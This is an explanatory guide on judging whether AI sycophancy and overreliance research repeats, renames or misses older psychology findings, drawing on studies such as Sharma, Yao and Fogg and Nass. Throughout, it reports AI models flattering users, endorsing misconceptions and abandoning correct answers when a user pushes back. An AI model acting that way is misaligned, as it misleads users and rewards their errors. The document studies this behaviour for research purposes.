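"Renamed" can go with another verdict, because a team can repeat a finding under a new name. "Missed" is a separate judgement, and it applies only if the older result would have changed the new study's design or conclusions.

The coder should finish steps 3 and 4 before looking at the results, because someone who already knows that two findings agree will tend to excuse differences between the study designs.

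### One name for many things, many names for one

A coder can make two mistakes in step 3 that psychologists have named. One is the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and so seeing repetition where there is none. The other is the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two things differ because their names do, and so missing repetition that did happen. Edward Thorndike warned against jingle in 1904, and Truman Kelley added jangle in 1927.

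Researchers often use the word "sycophancy" for different behaviours, a problem known as the jingle fallacy. Ye and colleagues sorted the behaviours in their 70 papers by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person. They also separated explicit sycophancy, such as open agreement or praise, from implicit sycophancy, which works through framing, tone or omission. The table shows the number of papers on each type, and a paper can appear in several cells.

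| | Factual claims | Opinions | The user's traits | The user's emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

An old experiment on compliments is relevant to the 12 papers about open praise of the user's traits. It has little to do with most of the 44 papers about factual claims, although all of these papers use the word "sycophancy".

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). All of them had published on sycophancy or a related topic, and 47 had written a paper in the review. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but the group agreed much less about what it is. They gave the highest rating to changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objects, and unwarranted praise also scored high, at 1.74.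 Responses that favour the user's position scored about the same whether they were explicit (1.13) or implicit (1.20). For responses to the user as a person, explicit behaviours averaged 1.15 and implicit ones only 0.14, close to neutral.

A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement. The average of all 106 experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.96, because individual quirks cancel out in a large group. By the standard formula linking these figures, the average of two experts' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.31, and reaching 0.8 would take about 18 experts. Agreement between two coders that something "is sycophancy" is therefore very weak evidence of how the field uses the word. It is safer to describe the behaviour and match on the description.

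Jingle also helps to explain why Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Ye and colleagues point out that if both benchmarks measured the same thing, opposite rankings would mean that at least one was faulty. But SycEval tests sycophancy about facts, while ELEPHANT tests it in personal advice. Companies now train models to resist factual objections, and that training doesn't necessarily make them franker about someone's marriage. However, Ye and colleagues don't say which versions of Gemini the two teams tested, so part of the reversal may come from comparing different models.

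A California bill, SB 1119, adds another meaning by defining "excessively sycophantic" behaviour by whether it is likely to impair a user's autonomy or decision making. That is much closer to what researchers usually call manipulation. A coder who relied on the bill's wording would look for precedents in research on flattery, but research on undue influence would be a better place to start.

Batzner and colleagues found an unusually clear example of a name change that could lead readers into the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two things differ because they have different names. Jaehyuk Lim and Bruce Lee called the behaviour they studied "sycophancy" in the August 2024 version of a preprint and "agreeableness bias" in the October version.

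Ingratiation is harder to place because it implies a goal, which a model may not have. The management researchers Kacmar, Carlson and Bratton define it broadly as an attempt to make oneself more attractive in the eyes of others. Jones's list of tactics includes complimenting people and conforming to their opinions, which closely match explicit praise and explicit agreement in the table above. The coder can record that the behaviours match but the motive may not, which is close enough for a finding about how people react to flattery.

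### Flattering computers and agreeable answers

Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a convincing answer that agrees with a mistake to one that corrects it. The study's design differs more from earlier social psychology research than this summary suggests, although the finding sounds like something social psychologists have known since the 1960s.

In their main experiment on people, Sharma and colleagues sorted 266 misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Anthropic's Claude 2 model assigned to each being true. For each misconception, they prepared a persuasive answer that agreed with it, picked from 4,096 attempts, and an answer that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Five crowd workers without internet access compared each pair. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

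The same part of the paper gives two figures for a preference model, a program that scores answers during training and has learned partly from human ratings. The model scored the agreeable answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeable answer higher than an explained correction 45% of the time. A coder could easily mistake either figure for a human preference and compare it with the results of an experiment on people.

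Fogg and Nass had 41 participants play a guessing game in which the computer asked yes-or-no questions to work out which animal a person had in mind. People who received empty praise felt better than those who received generic feedback, and rated their own performance, the interaction and the computer more highly. Sincere praise had much the same effect.

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) pooled earlier ingratiation experiments. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how others rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the person. The effects depended on the tactic, how transparent it was, and whether the person judging was its target or an observer.

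That last distinction matters here because the crowd workers were observers. Sharma and colleagues note that the person choosing between the answers is not the user who believes the misconception. They wanted to know whether independent people can tell a good argument for the truth from a good argument for a falsehood. Nobody flattered the crowd workers or agreed with them, so Fogg and Nass's result barely applies to their choices. The nearest older work is probably research on persuasion, which has long examined how people judge arguments on subjects they know little about.

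A separate analysis in the same paper is a much better match. Sharma and colleagues took about 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers from an existing dataset in which people had chosen the better answer in each pair. They used a language model to label 23 features of the answers, such as politeness or truthfulness, and then estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The people choosing had generally written the user's side of the conversation themselves, so they were judging answers that agreed or disagreed with their own beliefs.

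| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogg and Nass | 41 people, some of whom the computer had praised | The computer, the interaction and their own performance | Praise raised the ratings, even when people knew it was empty |
| Gordon | Targets and observers in many experiments | The ingratiator's performance and likeability | Small gain for performance, larger gain for liking |
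| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | Crowd workers reading about someone else's mistake | Which of two answers was better | They usually chose the correction, but less reliably on hard questions |
| Sharma and colleagues, existing ratings | People who had mostly written the user's messages | Which of two answers was better | Agreement with the user made a choice somewhat more likely |

The analysis of existing ratings should be classified as "extended". Psychologists had shown that people reward others for agreeing with them, and economists have found in laboratory experiments that managers paid more to workers whose opinions matched their own. Sharma and colleagues show that the same tendency appears in the data companies use to train chatbots, something no earlier researcher could have shown.

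The size of the effect also fits the older work. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Rating an answer is more like rating someone's performance than saying how much you like them, and Gordon found only a small effect on performance ratings. In a 2014 meta-analysis of structured job interviews, Levashina and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between tactics aimed at pleasing the interviewer and interview scores.

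Gordon's distinction between targets and observers also counts as a missed finding for the misconception experiment. It suggests repeating the comparison with people who hold the misconception, which would have cost little. They have more reason than observers to want the agreeable answer to be right, so the crowd workers' choices may understate how much real users prefer it.

Cheng (2025) is a closer successor to Fogg and Nass. It reports two experiments in which people received advice about a dispute with someone else. In one the dispute was hypothetical, and in the other participants used a chatbot to discuss a real conflict from their past. In both, sycophantic advice left people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Fogg and Nass didn't measure how people treat a third person afterwards, so this is also an extension, and a more important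 one.

Ye and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues that comes closer to repeating an old finding. It tested validating language separately from one-sided facts. Validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more and think better of it, as empty praise had done in a 1997 study. One-sided facts mainly made people's attitudes more extreme.

### How firm the old finding is

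Calling a finding a rediscovery assumes that the earlier literature had established it. Fogg and Nass divided 41 people among three conditions, about 14 in each, and an experiment that small can reliably detect only very large differences. Later experiments gave mixed results.

- *The more humanlike, the better?* (2010) had people play a trivia game with a computer that either flattered them or gave generic feedback. Recorded human speech didn't strengthen the flattery effect compared with a synthetic voice, although a theory based on how human the computer seems would predict that it should.
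- Chiasson (2004) looked for the effects of praise, politeness and team membership in children and found little evidence of any. The children responded positively whatever the computer did.
- Prook, Janssen and Gualeni (2015), in *The Negative Effects of Praise and Flattery*, had 42 people play an airport-management game. Half of them heard a computer voice say things like "Amazing!" about every 15 seconds. These players didn't rate the game any differently, and they scored about 3% lower in the test session (44,365 points against 45,883).

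Prook and colleagues' ratings seem to contradict Fogg and Nass, but "contradicted" would be too strong a verdict because differences between the designs could explain the disagreement. The voice that Prook and colleagues added blended in with a game already full of cheerful noises, and none of the participants noticed the addition. The evidence for the drop in scores is also weaker than it looks. The statistical test treated every play of a level as separate evidence, although the same 42 people played many levels each, and this makes a chance difference look more significant than it is.

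If a safety team finds that adults like a chatbot more when it flatters them, the result repeats Fogg and Nass, who had not settled the question. A team that found no such effect in children would repeat Chiasson, whose work is much less well known. The coder should therefore look for later tests of a candidate finding, including failed ones, before using it to criticize anyone.

### Overreliance and automation bias

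Overreliance on chatbots and automation bias look like two names for the same thing. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran one of the standard automation-bias experiments in 1999. Students did a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to events on their instruments. Some also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The instruments were always right, but the aid was occasionally wrong.

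Students who had the aid caught only about 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students who had just the instruments caught 97%. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it. Researchers call missing an event an error of omission and following bad advice an error of commission.

In a typical experiment on chatbots, Sunnie Kim and colleagues in 2024 had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right.

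The definitions of overreliance and automation bias match well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that researchers often describe overreliance as errors of commission. It also lists automation bias as one of several explanations for overreliance, alongside complacency and cognitive offloading (letting a tool do one's thinking). In that usage the terms aren't exact synonyms, because overreliance is a behavior and automation bias is a reason for it. But human-factors researchers have also used "automation bias" for the errors themselves, so it is fair to classify the core of the idea as renamed.

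The measures match less well. Skitka's students could always check the instruments, so following bad advice was a failure to check. Somebody with a medical question often has nothing to check against, and following a good adviser can be the best policy even though it means accepting the adviser's mistakes. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a person alone would answer 60% correctly, and the person can't tell which of the chatbot's answers are wrong. Someone who always follows the chatbot gets 90 right and accepts 10 wrong answers, while someone who follows it on a random half of the questions gets 75 right on average and accepts 5 wrong ones. Researchers who count only the wrong answers people accept would rate the first strategy twice as bad, even though it gets more questions right.

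A coder should ask whether participants in a chatbot experiment could check the chatbot's answers. If they could, the result probably repeats or extends the 1999 findings. If they couldn't, the experiment is about whom people trust when they can't judge for themselves, and psychologists' research on taking advice may be a better match.

Earlier research on overreliance concentrated on areas such as medicine, which have established standards for a good answer, but people now also ask chatbots whether to leave a job or a partner. Nobody can score those answers, so there is no equivalent of the 59% or 65% figures. People can also make errors of omission with chatbots, as when someone asks a chatbot to check a contract and signs because it raised no objection. A study of accepted answers would miss these errors.

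Remedies should be compared with earlier research, just as problems are. Human-factors researchers tried telling people how confident a machine was well before Kim and colleagues did. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave pilots continuously updated information about the confidence of a system that helps with ice on the aircraft, and the pilots made better use of the system. Kim and colleagues extended the idea from a display to the wording of a sentence, and found that the wording matters.

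### A finding with no obvious human precedent

The paper by Yao and colleagues on training stages contains one result that seems new and another that earlier research anticipated. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each family included a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and at least one version that had been through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

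In one test, Yao and colleagues had a user reply to a model's correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They divided the questions into fifths by how firmly the model held its answer. The base models mostly stood by their answers. Of the three that the researchers could test, two gave up no more than about 20% in any fifth, and the third exceeded that only in the two loosest fifths. The released assistants gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones.

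Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions. The same sentence placed before the question moved them on only 12% to 52%. Several models changed their firmest answers almost as readily as their weakest ones, so the researchers call the behaviour compliance rather than a response to evidence.

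Every candidate for a human precedent to this finding comes out as unrelated. Yao and colleagues can test the same family of models at each stage, although they can't say which ingredient of post-training causes the change. Psychologists can compare how readily people of different ages or upbringings conform, but they can't take the same person back to an earlier stage and start again. Asch's experiments are the nearest match for the behaviour, but they don't show when it arises. A paper that reported only this finding could reasonably omit psychology.

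The other result concerns deference to a claim that appears before the question. Every base model already gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to the same claim from a stranger who usually gets such things wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind for each released model on each dataset, and the released models matched their base models in 196 of the 200 comparisons. This result does have a precedent in a 1951 study by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, who gave people the same articles under the names of trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first.

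The results only partly match Hovland and Weiss. A sentence that just mentioned an option, such as "One of the listed options is B", moved the models at least half as much as the professor's endorsement did, so much of the professor's apparent influence comes from naming the option. A user who insisted on an answer also moved the models more than a professor who stated it plainly, which a simple theory of credibility doesn't predict. The label "extended" seems right for the ranking of sources.

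Separating the two behaviours also settled an argument among AI researchers, some of whom had found sycophancy in base models while others had found that post-training creates it. According to Yao and colleagues, the first group had mostly measured deference to an opinion in the question, and the second had measured giving in during a conversation. Both groups were right about the behaviour they had measured, but their results looked incompatible because they used the same name for both behaviours. The main experiments used fairly small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) and two-turn conversations, so the pattern may differ in the much larger assistants that most people use.

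### A method that may have been missed

Older research can also supply a method that newer researchers overlook. Batzner and colleagues argue that sycophancy means seeking human approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the answers. They found five approaches in use:

- giving the model a description of the user and seeing whether its answers shift to suit
- asking the model whether it is sure
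- planting misleading words in the question
- pairing an image with a false description
- using a second language model as the judge

Only one study in their sample used crowd workers to evaluate answers, and those workers rated the model's overall performance.

Older studies routinely asked people for their reactions. Fogg and Nass, for example, asked participants what they thought of the computer. Gordon found that the effect of ingratiation changes with how obvious it is, which is a specific reason to ask. A benchmark that counts flattering sentences doesn't show whether the flattery charms people or annoys them.

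The criticism holds if read narrowly, but it is partly out of date. Batzner and colleagues' sample includes the paper by Sharma and colleagues, who asked people to choose between agreeable and truthful answers. Those choices measure preference, not whether anyone noticed the sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues' questionnaire does measure whether people notice it, and Ye and colleagues report that the questionnaire separates perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, which users dislike to different degrees.

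A missing method is a fault only if the researchers' conclusion requires it. Yao and colleagues make claims about models, so they don't need to ask people how the answers feel. A team that claims users find its new model less sycophantic does need to ask them, and psychologists have known how to do that for decades.

### Tools for finding missed work

These checks assume that the coder has found the right candidates. Peer reviews can help, because reviewers often tell authors which papers they should have cited. *Recommending Missed Citations Identified by Reviewers* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2024) turned such requests into a dataset. It drew on 76,143 reviews of 21,598 papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, and extracted every work that a reviewer listed as a formal reference or a link. Reviewers had named missing work for 7,528 of the papers, or about 35%, with an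 average of 2.5 works each.

That share, over a third of papers, is a useful baseline for judging whether missing citations are peculiar to safety research. But these reviewers are poor guides to older psychology. Most of the works they named came from top AI conferences, and more than 60% had appeared within the three years before the paper under review, compared with under 40% of the works in the papers' own reference lists. Machine-learning reviewers therefore push reference lists towards recent machine learning. The extraction method would also miss a comment such as "the authors should look at the social psychology of flattery" if the reviewer gave no reference.

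The data end in 2022, before most of the sycophancy papers, but the approach still works on a small scale. ICLR publishes its reviews, and Sharma and colleagues' paper appeared there in 2024. A coder could read the reviews of every sycophancy paper submitted to ICLR and note whether anyone mentioned earlier research on people and how the authors replied.

Many people would now start with an AI search, but it can miss most of the relevant articles. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI tools on a set of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind some severe storms in western Europe. One of the team had already collected the set by hand for a published review. Each tool received the same instructions to find as many of the articles as possible. The best found 42, the worst found 7,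 and all five together found 57.

Limited access caused much of the problem. When the researchers signed in to their university library, one tool's count rose from 42 articles to 82 and another's from 15 to 79. Older work was harder to find, and signing in didn't fully fix that for every tool.

| Tool | Published before 2000 | Published from 2020 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, without library access | 28% | 59% |
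| Codex, with library access | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Code, without library access | 6% | 33% |
| Claude Code, with library access | 39% | 93% |

The benchmark covers one topic in meteorology, and newer tools may do better. But earlier research on sycophancy is probably harder to find. Every article in the benchmark contained the exact phrase the tools were looking for, whereas Jones's *Ingratiation* uses different words from the people who ought to find it. Social psychology from the 1950s and 1960s is also older than nearly everything in the benchmark, and some of it exists only in books. So if an AI search without library access reports no earlier work on a subject, that is very weak evidence that there is none.

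Al Kalbani and colleagues also gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles and asked them to separate articles that discuss the weather pattern in substance from those that mention it in passing. All three identified the 18 substantial articles, but they also classed 40% to 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. A coder who uses such a tool to suggest precedents can expect a long list, with many entries irrelevant to the finding.

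A method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake can also estimate how many relevant older works a search has missed. Two people search separately and compare lists. If one finds 30 works, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. Together they have found 38, so about 12 are probably still missing. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but they rarely are, because both people tend to find the famous papers. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small, so the true number missing is likely to be higher. It helps if one searcher is a social psychologist, who will think of search terms that the other wouldn't.
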